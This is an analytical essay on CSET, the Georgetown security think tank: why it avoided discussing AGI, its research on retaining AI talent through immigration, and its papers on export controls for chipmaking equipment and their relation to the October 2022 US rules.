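Electricity gave armies some new weapons, but it changed them much more through communications, transport and supply. Toner expected the same of AI. She thought that in 50 or 100 years, its effect on data storage and logistics would look more important than its effect on weapons. She also expected the Pentagon to use AI in its back offices long before two drone swarms fought each other over the South China Sea. On this view, asking which country will "get AI first" is a little strange, like asking who got electricity first.

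According to the episode's summary, Toner considered talk of an AI "arms race" premature. In the conversation, she called it premature to put AI weapons at the center of the discussion, because the systems of 2019 were so unsuited to a battlefield, where an enemy actively tries to deceive them. She agreed with Wiblin that it was odd to emphasize an arms race in a technology that companies mainly used to recommend videos and music. But she thought the competition between the United States and China was real, with AI as one part of it, and that an army's job was to be paranoid about what its rivals might be developing.

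Wiblin thought the comparison with electricity raised a difficulty for CSET, because an institute for electricity and security in the late nineteenth century might have had very little influence. Toner said she hadn't thought about this as much as she would have liked, but she suspected that people could have done more to anticipate what electricity would make possible, such as faster communication between commanders and their units. She wanted CSET to do that kind of thinking about AI, but it had not started because it was concentrating on competition with China.

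Toner was hardly playing AI down by comparing it with electricity, which remade daily life between about 1870 and 1950. Someone who expected transformative AI in Open Philanthropy's sense could have used the same example. But electricity spread gradually, with no single point at which everything changed. The idea of AGI includes such a point, or at least a fairly short period, when machines become able to do most of the cognitive work that people do. If that is coming, it makes sense to ask who will get there first. Electricity also doesn't act on instructions or pursue a goal, so the comparison leaves out the possibility of losing control of AI.

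She also used a test, which she credited to Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, of replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a statement and seeing whether it still makes sense. Under this test, the proposal that the United States should keep AI out of foreign hands becomes a plan to stop other countries from learning statistics.

Wiblin also raised a case where the test seems to fail. In the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured or destroyed tanks, a method presumably worth keeping secret. Toner replied that this was more like a particular model or dataset, which a government might well protect, than the whole field. The distinction is a good one and made her test useful against the policies she had in mind.

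Replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" is a poor test for claims about the future. "Advanced statistics may one day outperform people at most jobs" and "we could lose control of advanced statistics" both sound absurd, but either might be true of AI, because the test only compares a claim with what the methods already look like. Anyone who adopted the habit would learn to dismiss talk of AGI along with the bad export rules. Toner offered the test as advice about current policy, and there is no sign that she intended this wider effect.

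In the interview, Toner discussed GPT-2 only as a lesson about openness. OpenAI had recently built the language model, which could write convincing text, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Researchers had been outraged even though OpenAI had explained its decision, so Toner expected a worse reaction if the government tried to restrict publication. Neither she nor Wiblin treated GPT-2 as evidence about how general AI was becoming.

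### The question about general reasoning

Wiblin raised the subject of AGI without using the term. He asked Toner whether people in Washington or at CSET thought about systems that learned language and general principles of reasoning, and could then act in unfamiliar areas as people do.

She answered that it was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about on weekends. She said Washington had "a healthy skepticism" of the idea. CSET wanted its work to be useful for near-term decisions, so the subject wasn't "in our wheelhouse".

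This is the clearest statement from CSET's early days about why it avoided AGI, and it is fairly candid. Toner described a limit on the center's work, without calling the idea foolish or pretending she had never come across it. With the word "healthy," she mildly endorsed the skeptics but left room for taking the idea seriously in private.

The limit fits poorly with the examples she gave elsewhere in the interview. Asked for a past success in the field, she named the RAND Corporation, whose analysts worked out early in the Cold War how nuclear deterrence might function. She also suggested that generals might have avoided much of the suffering in the trenches of the First World War if they had understood the machine gun in advance. Both examples involve thinking about a kind of war that nobody had yet fought. Matheny's previous job, at IARPA, had also encouraged looking further ahead. He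 told the Harvard audience that IARPA's research took five to ten years to produce results, and that the agency was free to study problems that were not yet priorities.

Toner also thought that people in government could often improve things slightly by having "a slightly different set of considerations in mind". She recalled from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson that Robert Kennedy had affected decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis because he was thinking about civilians more than the others in the room were, though she called the example grandiose. An official who worried about AGI could act on that advice without mentioning AGI.

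### The missing terms

The texts introducing CSET use almost none of the vocabulary of advanced AI. The terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "transformative" do not appear in Georgetown's launch announcement, its interview with Matheny, or CSET's 2021 funding announcement. In the podcast, Wiblin used the word "transformative" twice, but Toner never did. CSET's annual report for 2024 doesn't use any of the four terms either, although by then CSET was holding workshops on "highly capable AI agents".

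The word "general" does appear often, but in a different sense. Matheny called AI a "general purpose technology", with uses from medicine to war. Many industries can use such a technology, as they use electricity, even if each system does only one job. General intelligence would be a property of a single system, though the two ideas are easy to confuse.

Announcements and interviews are better evidence of how CSET wanted to appear than of everything its researchers considered. An analyst can define AGI in a footnote of a long report, but a university press office would cut that definition from an announcement.

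### Four explanations

CSET's founders may have spoken this way because they believed what they said, because officials were asking about other things, because their funder wanted caution, because they feared officials would stop listening if they talked about AGI, or for several of these reasons at once.

There is good evidence that the founders believed what they said about the AI of 2019. Matheny was using the Flubber line at least ten months before the grant, so he didn't adopt it to please Open Philanthropy. He could also defend it in detail, as he did at Harvard when he explained how little effort it took to make an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. As a serving official, though, he was used to watching his words. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) said he had brought no slides because they were much harder to get through government review.

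CSET's sincerity about the state of AI in 2019 also doesn't explain why it didn't discuss what AI might become by 2030. Open Philanthropy's staff thought, roughly, that current systems were primitive and that AGI might still arrive within twenty years. Toner told Wiblin that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. CSET could naturally have used this point to introduce the subject of AGI to officials if it had wanted to.

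Demand from officials explains CSET's choice of topics well. Toner said that conversations with officials drove many of them, and when the China commission sent its questions in advance, she could take most of her answers from drafts CSET already had. Matheny said that policymakers' interest in AI had grown much faster than the supply of analysis. But the demand was broader than CSET's output. The Federation of American Scientists publicized the 2017 JASON study for the Pentagon, which had AGI in its title, and the man who asked Matheny about the 100 trillion simulations clearly wanted to discuss something more advanced than image classifiers.

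CSET also chose its own words. Toner said that after hearing what interested officials, the staff decided "what framing we want to use" and exactly which version of the question to study. Officials' interest can explain why CSET would write a report on Chinese AI, but CSET decided whether that report would consider what China might do with AGI.

Of the four explanations for CSET's vocabulary, the funder's caution is the weakest. Open Philanthropy trusted CSET to communicate carefully, but the founders already talked this way before they received the money, and nobody has shown that the foundation asked them to. CSET maintained that it was independent, and Murdick said in 2021 that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics, with experts setting the agenda. A grantee would probably say this whether or not it was true. The caution may still have mattered indirectly, since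 a foundation nervous about publicity had good reason to choose a director who already talked about Flubber.

Concern for credibility is probably part of the explanation, though it has the least direct evidence. Toner's advice on being taken seriously in Washington was to get older, know your subject, and think about what the other person is interested in. She said that CSET asked two outside fellows at leading AI labs whether it was "making any silly mistakes". A six-month-old organization whose staff included a former judge and a former CIA analyst had a lot to lose by raising an idea that its audience regarded with "healthy skepticism". In September 2025, when Toner was CSET's interim executive director, Axios published an interview with her headlined *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*. The phrase fits this explanation, but a headline is weak evidence, and it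 doesn't show which risk or which years she meant.

The podcast is a partial test of the credibility explanation. If CSET avoided talking about AGI only to protect its standing, its staff should have discussed it more freely with friendly audiences. Wiblin's listeners were about as friendly as any, and he told them that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. Toner still gave a short answer to his direct question. But anyone in Washington could listen, and she was applying for a green card and expected to need a security clearance one day, so she had reasons to speak as though officials were listening.

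Early drafts of CSET's reports would be more informative than a count of how often the reports mention AGI, because all four explanations predict a low count. If authors had written passages on AGI and editors had removed them, that would suggest concern for credibility or for the funder's wishes. If nobody had written any, sincere judgment and official demand would be more likely explanations. Records of what officials asked for would show whether CSET ever turned down a request for work on AGI. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, told *The Hoya* that the letters of the grant agreement set out CSET's mission, so those letters should show whether Open Philanthropy had attached any conditions about language.

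The date when CSET's staff began to speak more freely about artificial general intelligence would not help much to explain why they had avoided the term. If they avoided it out of sincere judgment, they would have changed when the systems improved. If they were responding to demand, they would have changed when officials started asking about it, and if they were protecting their credibility, when the subject became respectable. All three happened within a few months of each other after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

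## CSET's work on AI talent and immigration

In a podcast interview, Toner placed general-reasoning AI outside CSET's area of expertise, but immigration was well within it. Wiblin asked her in the same interview whether changing immigration law so that AI scientists could come to America was the "no-brainer" of AI policy, and she said it was, if you ignored the politics. Wiblin and Harris, summarizing the episode, called immigration the main policy area that AI advances should affect today.

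Toner thought the United States was winning the competition for AI talent and could lose it only through its own mistakes. Two friends she had while living in Beijing, who were studying machine learning at Tsinghua, one of China's top universities, took it as obvious that American companies offered the best internships. She had also shown the congressional commission on China a chart of where patent holders moved. She estimated by eye that the United States had a net gain of around 190,000 people and China a net loss of around 50,000, and she guessed that a chart of AI researchers would look similar. She expected the best researchers to leave if the United States tried to keep AI within its borders.

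### Counting the people

The topic of AI talent suited CSET, a new think tank with a data science team, because skilled workers are an input to AI progress, governments already keep records on them, and officials decide every day who gets a visa. CSET's September 2019 agenda, *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019), argued that algorithms, hardware and data are useless without people who can work with them.

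Companies' estimates of the amount of AI talent differed more than thirtyfold because they counted different groups. The Chinese company Tencent put the world's AI researchers and practitioners at 300,000, the Canadian company Element AI counted 22,000 researchers with PhDs, and a third, Diffbot, found over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. Nobody had a credible figure for China. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore occasionally used figures for graduate students in computer science and computer engineering, for whom better data existed.

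CSET turned to immigration because training more Americans would take years. Applications to Berkeley's doctoral program in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while the entering class grew only from 10 to 38. Universities were short of teachers, partly because companies were hiring faculty away.

### Who stays

CSET published its main study, *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, in December 2019. Remco Zwetsloot and his co-authors gathered the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. They also analyzed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals and drew on several surveys.

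About two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs came from abroad, and the number of domestic students had not grown since 1990. Around 90 percent of the international PhD graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The five-year stay rate was above 90 percent for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75 percent for Europeans.

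Fewer than 20 percent of the group left within five years, and less than 20 percent of those who left went to China, so under 4 percent of the whole group had gone to China by then. That figure was useful for answering an official who believed that American universities were training China's AI workforce.

Zwetsloot and his co-authors reported no evidence that retention had fallen, although a decline would have helped their case for reform. They argued that retention was at risk. An Indian AI graduate applying for a green card could face a wait of around 50 years. Optional Practical Training, the program that lets foreign students work after graduating, was under legal and political attack, and other countries were recruiting hard. The first article to cover the study, Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), repeated the warning, quoting a line about "potentially irreversible consequences".

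The warning was a forecast, and the study's data weaken it slightly. Indian students faced some of the longest green card waits but still had one of the highest stay rates, so the waits weren't yet driving many of them out.

The careful stay rates covered only PhD graduates. American universities produced about 44,000 international master's graduates in AI-related fields each year and only about 3,000 PhDs, so the rates described about one graduate in sixteen. No government survey tracked the others, and Zwetsloot urged the government to extend its annual survey of PhD graduates to cover them. The research group EIG has since argued that the United States fails to keep most of the students it trains, while accepting that roughly 90 percent of Chinese PhD graduates in science and engineering remain. Both claims can be true because PhDs are such a small share of the total.

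The authors recommended easier routes from study to work, a visa for entrepreneurs, and faster permanent residence, possibly by lifting the numerical limits for graduates in demand. They also recommended narrow security measures, such as an interagency task force and closer tracking of foreign recruitment programs. The September agenda had argued that blanket bans would push companies to move research abroad, where other countries could acquire it more easily.

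CSET continued the work in 2020. A CSET survey of 254 AI PhD graduates found that 80 percent had planned on careers in the United States. Another team found that 66 percent of the most promising American AI startups had at least one immigrant founder, according to slides CSET later presented.

### From reports to policy

The clearest evidence of CSET's influence is in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body of technologists, executives and former officials. The first two notes in the report's chapter *The Talent Competition* cite CSET's two 2019 reports. One note repeats the conflicting estimates from Tencent, Element AI and Diffbot, and the other supports the claim that the number of American students in AI doctoral programs had not grown since 1990. CSET also had a direct route to the commission through Jason Matheny, whom the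 *Final Report* lists as a member.

The commission's proposals are harder to credit to CSET. The commissioners wanted green cards for foreigners who earned science and technology PhDs at American universities, twice as many employment-based green cards, an entrepreneur visa, and a new visa for people in emerging technologies. Their notes cite economists at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research on entrepreneurs and, for the emerging technology visa, a *Wired* article from February 2019, the month Georgetown announced CSET. According to a commentary posted by CSET, an immigration bill from the Biden administration already included several of the proposals.

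Other think tanks were making the same argument. CNAS's *America Desperately Needs AI Talent, Immigrants Included* (2019) appeared in the same month as CSET's main study. CSET probably contributed numbers more than ideas, and advocates kept using its figures. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration*, for example, relied on them to argue for easier entry.

On 4 February 2022 the House passed a bill on competition with China that would have exempted science and technology PhDs, and some master's graduates, from the annual limits on green cards. The vote was 222 to 210, with only one Republican in favor, according to the law firm Norris McLaughlin. The Senate's version had no such exemption. Gilmer and Kreighbaum reported in *STEM Immigration Measure Hits Dead End as Competition Hopes Dim* that an attempt to add a similar provision to the defense bill had also failed. The annual limit on employment-based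 green cards was 140,000, and more than 1.4 million applications were waiting.

Negotiators dropped the exemption after Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said he would oppose all of the House's immigration provisions. *Plan to Grant More Green Cards to STEM Graduates Resurfaces* quotes his reason, that they were "completely unrelated" to countering China. Gilmer and Cohen reported in *Science, Technology Immigration Measure Gets Eleventh-Hour Plea* that Senator Maria Cantwell had lobbied him in person. The chips law passed that summer without the exemption, which AAU's *Research Security Provisions Not Enacted in CHIPS and Science Act of 2022* (2023) lists among the provisions left out.

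Grassley rejected the link between immigration and national security that CSET had spent three years documenting. Zwetsloot had argued for that link again in a paper for another Washington think tank, projecting that by 2025 China would produce 77,000 science and engineering PhDs a year and the United States 40,000 (Zwetsloot 2021). Framing AI policy as national security may have helped CSET get a hearing, but it didn't win over the senator whose vote mattered on immigration.

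There is no record that CSET's research led to the House provision. Scientific societies, including AIBS (2022), wrote to Congress to support the provision, and the idea was older than CSET's reports.

Toner had expected this kind of trouble. She told Wiblin in 2019 that immigration bills tended to "snowball" into fights over the whole system, so CSET was looking for changes that agencies or the president could make alone. President Biden took that route in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed officials to speed up visa processing for AI experts, clarify the routes for people of extraordinary ability and for startup founders, and set up a program to find and attract talent overseas (Federal Register, 2023). Several instructions only required officials to "consider" a change, and none could raise the limits that Congress sets.

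The order closely matches CSET's 2019 strategy, but that similarity is the only evidence that the strategy influenced it. Some of the measures, including changes to the H-1B visa for skilled workers, were already under way, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. EIG has warned that tightening the rules for foreign students and skilled workers would make retention worse. In *Building talent and institutional readiness*, published in June 2026, Ray still urged Washington to attract the world's best researchers.

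The feared exodus has not shown up among researchers already in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did, while ten were at Chinese companies or universities. This supports CSET's finding on retention more than its warning. The study cannot measure how many people decided not to come.

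### Whether more talent is better

Zwetsloot and colleagues did not mention AGI in their September agenda, and they treated a larger AI workforce as good for the country. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher, calling visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity". They presented this bottleneck as harm caused by bad policy. Someone who expected AGI and thought the world unprepared for it might see the same restrictions as a crude way to slow its development.

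The authors briefly mentioned risk, writing that the United States needed enough talent to anticipate and defend against uses of AI that could harm society, and that shortages had already delayed this work. They didn't ask whether extra researchers might also bring those dangers sooner. Their evidence of a shortage was mostly job postings, salaries and employers' opinions. These show what companies want, and a company racing a rival wants more researchers whether or not the race is a good idea.

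Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 50 of them working on safety, and easier visas bring in 10 percent more of each kind. The country then has 55 safety researchers and 1,045 others, so safety work keeps pace. But Congress and diplomats do not work any faster. If the extra researchers make powerful AI arrive sooner, there is less time to write laws and negotiate agreements. Muehlhauser gave this as a possible downside of faster progress when he described sign uncertainty a year later.

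CSET could have given good answers to the objection that attracting AI researchers to the United States speeds up AI. A researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston doesn't add to the world's supply of talent, and she speeds up AI overall only if American colleagues, money and computers make her more productive. They probably do, or she would have less reason to move. But her move also shifts work to the United States, where American safety advocates have some chance of influencing the government. If the United States has a wider lead, its developers may feel able to spend more time on safety.

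The commission used the same migration to make a more aggressive argument. "Immigration policy can also slow China's progress," it wrote, because Beijing would have to choose between losing more of its scientists and forbidding them to study abroad. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly out of concern that officials fixated on technological superiority, but the commission cited CSET's data and recommended immigration as a way to stay ahead.

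CSET's proposals probably had little effect on the speed of AI. More than 80 percent of about 3,000 international AI PhDs a year were already staying in the United States, so retaining all of them would have added fewer than 600 people a year, though easier entry might have drawn in others. By the same arithmetic, the gains for safety were also small. This is a decent defense of the proposals, but CSET did not spell it out for readers.

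The paper could have raised part of the trade-off without mentioning AGI. It recommended that the government fund "neglected but important research areas" as it trained more people, but didn't name any. Testing and assurance, which Open Philanthropy later singled out as a goal worth funding, would have been an obvious candidate even for the AI of 2019.

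## CSET's work on chips and export controls

CSET wanted the United States to admit more AI researchers. It also wanted the United States and its allies to keep certain chipmaking machines from China through export controls, which are rules that restrict the sale of named goods or technology abroad. Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer with a master's degree in physics, wrote most of the CSET papers recommending this.

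Helen Toner had seemed to give the opposite advice in her 2019 testimony to Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. She thought AI was too broad and too openly shared to keep inside the country. In the transcript by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin sums up her message as "Don't put on export controls and things like that", and she does not correct him.

Toner told Wiblin that such a restriction makes sense if a country can contain the technology and if researchers agree that it should. Rockets meet both conditions, because everyone in the field knows that a rocket is basically a missile. AI met neither, because even companies gave away software tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and she thought it would be extremely hard to persuade researchers that their work was a military secret.

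Broad controls on AI research would also have restricted many of the foreign graduates CSET wanted the United States to keep. When a foreign citizen in an American lab starts work on a controlled technology, the law treats this as a "deemed export", as though the knowledge had left the country.

She didn't rule out every restriction. CSET's summary of her testimony, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion*, mentions the costs of "any restrictive measures that are not highly targeted". That left room for a control on something narrow, physical and hard to copy.

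### The chokepoint argument

In a second interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, Toner explained how CSET chose its target. She said a government that wants to deny something to another country should ask what that country will do instead. Refusing to sell it light bulbs is pointless, because it can buy them anywhere. A chokepoint is a product with only one or very few sellers that a newcomer can't easily replace.

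Her main example was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. A chip holds billions of tiny switches called transistors, and a chip factory, or "fab", uses light to print their pattern onto silicon. Chipmakers name each generation of the technology, or node, after a size in nanometers. Smaller nodes fit more transistors on each chip and make computing cheaper and faster. EUV machines print the finest patterns, and in 2020 a fab needed them to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometers, the most advanced node.

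In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) showed how the chip industry had narrowed. They counted 94 chipmakers that made, or planned to make, chips at 180 nanometers or below, the standard of 1999. Only 26 could make chips at 45 nanometers, and only three had reached or planned to reach 5. A leading fab cost more than $10 billion, with equipment making up as much as 80 percent of that. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the equipment market, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. China produced about 2 percent of the world's equipment.

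The lack of other sellers of lithography tools matters only if China can't soon build its own. According to Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), the Shanghai company SMEE had reportedly developed an older kind of lithography tool for 90-nanometer chips by January 2021 and was planning one for 28-nanometer chips. No fab was using SMEE's tools for mass production, and Khan expected the planned tool to process chips at less than a third of the speed of the leading machines. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools and might never succeed.

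China's own spending had done little to close the gap. Of the first $12.7 billion that a Chinese state fund spent on the chip industry, 65 percent went to fabs, which had to be equipped with foreign machines, and 8 percent went to equipment and materials.

The last step in the argument is that China continues to depend on imported chips. Chinese companies that can't make advanced chips have to import them, mostly from American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms. The governments of those countries can then block sales to a weapons laboratory while allowing sales to a phone company. Blocking sales would achieve nothing if China could make the chips itself.

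The argument depends on every step, and the United States did not control all of them. It made no EUV machines, so the strongest chokepoint was in the Netherlands. Khan therefore included a fallback in which the United States and Japan would control exports of other essential tools, such as those for etching and inspection, if the Dutch refused to take part.

Controls on chipmaking machines are also relatively easy to enforce. Unlike finished chips, the machines fill rooms, break easily, and are usually installed with help from their makers. Toner said that moving an EUV machine from the Netherlands to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets. Khan found no case of anyone in China diverting chipmaking equipment from one fab to another.

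Khan kept controls on selling chip design software to Chinese chip designers as a backup option, even though American companies held 96 percent of the market. This was partly because software is harder to control, since people can pirate it. Toner had made a similar point to the commission about AI.

### What the papers recommended

Khan and Flynn wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse export licenses for lithography equipment capable of making chips at 45 nanometers or below. All three countries already required licenses for this equipment but typically granted them. They proposed that the countries then refuse licenses for other key equipment by default.

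They estimated that the controls would cut Chinese companies' share of the world's chip capacity from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, they estimated a drop from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. China made many chips but few advanced ones, so the controls would mostly prevent an advanced industry from developing.

They took a very different approach to the chips themselves, advising democracies to keep exporting advanced chips to China for peaceful commercial use and to refuse sales only to the military and the state surveillance apparatus. A ban on all sales would have given China's own fabs the customers they needed to grow.

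Two shorter CSET briefs recommended the same combination. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* identified lithography as the primary chokepoint for the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* warned that if the allies didn't act together, China might buy from other suppliers, which would hurt American companies without restricting China much. It said Taiwan in particular would probably be reluctant to control chips.

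In his 2021 paper, Khan worked out the plan in detail. He ranked the goals, starting with slowing the construction of Chinese fabs. If that failed, governments should try to slow China's progress in chip design. If either succeeded, they should control access to finished chips for a limited set of dangerous uses. He also compared four possible thresholds for the equipment controls:

| Controls cover equipment for chips at | Cost of the older chips still allowed, compared with 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
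|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | $0 | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps with little effect on capacity |

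Suppose a Chinese laboratory can't import chips and has a project that would need $100 million of 5-nanometer chips. Under the 16-nanometer threshold, it would have to spend about $500 million on older chips, and under the 45-nanometer threshold, about $2.5 billion. A government could pay that for one weapons program but would struggle to pay it for every purpose at once. The controls would therefore work more like a heavy tax on computing than a ban.

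Khan and Flynn had proposed a 45-nanometer threshold nine months earlier. Khan called it the boldest option, but he thought a threshold of 28 or 16 nanometers would work for longer. China already had substantial capacity at 40 nanometers and was developing its own tools for the older nodes. The 45-nanometer limit would also have cost foreign equipment makers far more in sales.

Both papers argued that equipment makers would lose little in the long run. Demand for chips doesn't depend on where they are made, so a machine that ASML can't sell in China should eventually go to a fab in Taiwan or Arizona. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, made much the same argument when the Dutch government stopped the company's EUV sales to China. Khan accepted that equipment makers would have losses in the meantime, because Chinese subsidies had encouraged extra purchases, and suggested that governments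 compensate them with research funding equal to their lost margins.

*Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that overly broad restrictions would harm the United States more than China. It said that the United States would not stop China from making basic chips any more than it had stopped Japan or Korea. Khan also warned that broad controls on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry, because private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while Beijing's subsidies came to about $15 billion.

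Khan also estimated that at most 6,000 of the roughly 241,000 workers in the American chip industry were Chinese citizens doing highly skilled technical work. Strict deemed-export rules would force companies to lay off these people and would speed their return to China. Some were already waiting up to eight months for a license. He cited CSET's immigration research and recommended exemptions.

### A reason about AI safety, in a box

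Most of the reasons in these papers would have been familiar to defense officials. Khan and Flynn cited supercomputers for designing hypersonic and nuclear weapons, as well as drones, 5G, surveillance and AI. They did not mention AGI or AI much more advanced than that of 2020.

Khan's 2021 paper went further and proposed, in a box called "An AI Governance Proposal", that the United States and its allies monitor sales of the chips needed to affordably train the most advanced AI systems. Sellers would report who bought the chips, which kinds and how many. Governments could then restrict buyers who were developing AI "unsafely or unethically" in ways that might start a race to the bottom on the safety of advanced systems. Cloud computing companies would have to check the identity and plans of very large customers, since a company can rent a chip's computing power without importing the chip.

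This is close to the worry about races and accidents that led Open Philanthropy to fund CSET. It treats the amount of computing power a buyer has as a warning sign and makes safety a reason to act. The box doesn't use the term AGI, and a licensing officer could read it as a small extension of existing practice. The recommendations in the executive summary mention AI only in military systems and surveillance. A single phrase near the start refers to developing technology "safely and ethically."

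Khan also pointed out that controls on training chips can delay a country that has to train its own systems, but don't stop it from copying someone else's. Companies and universities published many of their trained models, and anyone who has one needs only the less demanding chips that run it.

It is hard to say how much the chip researchers were thinking about AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), host Jordan Schneider remarks to Toner that CSET wrote about chip controls in 2020 but never published an analysis predicting AI's arrival by 2027. Toner replies that she comes from the AI safety community but that most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. Analysts who didn't expect AGI would have had no reason to disguise a concern about it as one about hypersonic missiles.

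### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department announced new export controls on China, which CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the most expansive export control action in decades. The controls restricted China's ability to obtain certain high-end chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that companies had to suspend some of their activities in China at once unless they secured exemptions. One provision also limited what American citizens and green card holders could do there.

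The parts on manufacturing and supercomputers match CSET's advice fairly well. Khan had proposed controls on equipment and named supercomputing centers among the buyers to refuse. The chip controls went further than CSET had recommended, because they applied to sales to China in general, not only to the military, the police and similar buyers. The announcement also came from one government, while Khan had wanted the chip-producing countries to act together and had warned that broad unilateral controls could cause the American industry to decline.

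Wiblin told Toner in 2025 that CSET was one of the groups whose analysis and suggestions had led to the controls, and his summary of the episode calls CSET influential. He gives no evidence for either claim, and 80,000 Hours shares a major donor with CSET. Toner made a weaker claim, that CSET had identified the equipment chokepoints in 2019 "and that has been controlled". She did not say that CSET's work led to the controls.

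Former CSET staff took government posts close to decisions about chips. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists Khan as a former CSET fellow who became a director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council. According to his biography at IFP, he also served as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department issues the controls. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first senior fellows, held the same title at the council before becoming the White House's special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Their posts don't show that either man worked on the October rules. Ambrose names Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the controls.

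Governments and other think tanks also had the idea of restricting chip technology exports. The Dutch government stopped the EUV sales in 2019, before Khan and Flynn published their paper. In 2020, the Trump administration required chipmakers worldwide to get a license before using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, complied. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), published the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, recommended that democracies rethink their high-end technology exports. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, recommended joint controls by chip-producing countries.

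CSET probably did more to supply details for the controls than to set their direction. Officials who already wanted to slow China's chip industry could use its papers to find out which tools mattered, who made them, and what each threshold would cost. Toner told Schneider that CSET had worked closely with the Biden administration on a related measure, controls on American investment in foreign technology, by asking officials how they would implement it and whether they had the information they needed. This is direct evidence that CSET had access to officials, but on a different rule. The evidence supports the claim that CSET helped with the October 2022 controls, but not that it caused them.

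Toner thought policymakers had since neglected the equipment controls. Debate in Washington focused on chips, while officials granted many equipment licenses that her colleagues considered hard to justify. She called this "kind of a mistake" because she thought any controls on chips should build on the equipment controls.

The Trump administration loosened the chip controls in August 2025, when it decided to let Nvidia and AMD sell a range of advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a 15 percent payment to the government, according to CNAS's *Export Controls* (2025). By Toner's interview the next month, China had decided not to allow in the Nvidia chips that Washington had been arguing about. Toner suspected that China was bargaining and wanted the Americans to beg it to buy. Both governments changed course within weeks, so a description of the chip controls from autumn 2025 may be out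 of date by late 2026.

### What the controls were for

In the 2025 interview, Toner complained mainly that Washington had never agreed on the purpose of the controls. At first, officials cited China's military and its human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that these were odd reasons to restrict large data center chips, since drones carry much smaller chips and the image and speech recognition used in surveillance does not need a huge cluster.

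The official reason for the controls then became limiting China's ability to build very advanced AI systems. Toner found this the most sensible of the reasons, because keeping a rival from accumulating large numbers of the best chips is a reasonable way to slow such work. But by 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, was saying that winning meant having a larger share of the chip market. That reversed the earlier reasoning by counting each chip sold to China as a success.

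Her criticism of the first reason is a little too quick. Khan and Flynn's military examples included designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, which requires supercomputers, and the October rules covered supercomputers. The military reason fits that part of the policy but does not explain the restrictions on large clusters of AI chips for ordinary Chinese companies.

A critic could blame the near-term framing for this muddle. On this view, CSET and others justified chip policy by pointing to missiles and surveillance, so when the government restricted AI chips, it could not honestly explain why they mattered. If officials had said from the start that they feared what someone might train on 100,000 of the best chips, everyone could have judged the policy by that standard.

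This is partly true, since the reason that best fits the chip controls is the one closest to AGI. But CSET had published a version of that reason 21 months before the October rules, in Khan's box linking AI chips to the safety of advanced systems, so officials could have used it. CSET's main recommendation was also to control equipment, and the case for that never depended on AGI, because keeping China reliant on imported chips gives the United States leverage over nuclear design, surveillance and AI.

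The timing also weakens the critic's argument. The move to market share came in 2025, when people in Washington were discussing AGI openly and several companies said they were building it. If silence about AGI had caused the confusion, it should have eased once the silence ended, but it got worse.

Toner gave two causes of her own. The first was that AI is a complicated, general-purpose technology with many parts, so different people could attach different goals to the same control. The second was that for several years "China bad" was one of the few points of agreement in American politics, so a policy that would hurt China could win support without anyone having to say what it should achieve or how to tell whether it was working. The second cause explains more, because it accounts for both the early support and the later quarrel over Nvidia's sales, on which a coalition that had agreed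 only on hurting China had no shared position.

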